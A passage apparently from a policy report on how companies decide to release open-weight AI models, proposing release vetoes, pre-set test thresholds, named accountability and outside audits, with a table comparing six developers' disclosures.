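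Outsiders cannot learn from published weights how the company decided to release them. A researcher who finds that a model is good at hacking cannot tell from the weights whether the safety staff missed this, accepted it, or objected and were overruled.

### What would show that a team is effective

A safety team that has never delayed a release may lack the power to do so, or it may have resolved every problem early enough that no delay was needed. Outsiders need other evidence to know which is true.

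Under a stated veto, the company would name a person or committee that can stop a release, and say who can overrule them. The veto is worth more if its holder does not report to the head of model development and cannot easily lose their job for using it.

The company would publish its fine-tuned models' scores on worst-case tests, along with the score that would have stopped the release. It should set that score before testing.

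If one named person signs the release decision, journalists, regulators and the board know whom to question about it. A committee can serve the same purpose if it records how its members voted.

An outside audit goes further than outside testing of the model because the auditor would examine the company itself. For instance, the auditor could check that staff finished the required tests before the release and that the executives saw the results.

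The table applies these criteria to what six developers have disclosed.

| Developer | Veto | Worst-case test results | Who is responsible | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The committee's approval, for stronger models | None published | The committee | Concordia AI tested V4-Pro-0813 |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer's approval | Full report promised for Muse Spark Open | The Chief AI Officer | Apollo tested the original, closed Muse Spark |
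| Nvidia | An independent committee, at the highest risk level only | None published | Depends on the risk level | None disclosed before release |
| OpenAI | None for safety staff, who advise the leaders | Published for gpt-oss, without the limit | Senior leaders | METR reviewed the method and SecureBio ran tests |
| Thinking Machines | None stated | A conclusion without scores | Nobody named | Four organisations tested Inkling |
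| Z.ai | None published | None published | Nobody named | Security partners, whose results are unpublished |

None of the six companies appears to have published an outside audit of how it decided to release an open-weight model. METR's review of gpt-oss came closest, but it did not cover the release decision. An auditor could report when the company set its limit, when it ran the tests, who approved the release and whether any of the safety staff objected, all without revealing dangerous details.
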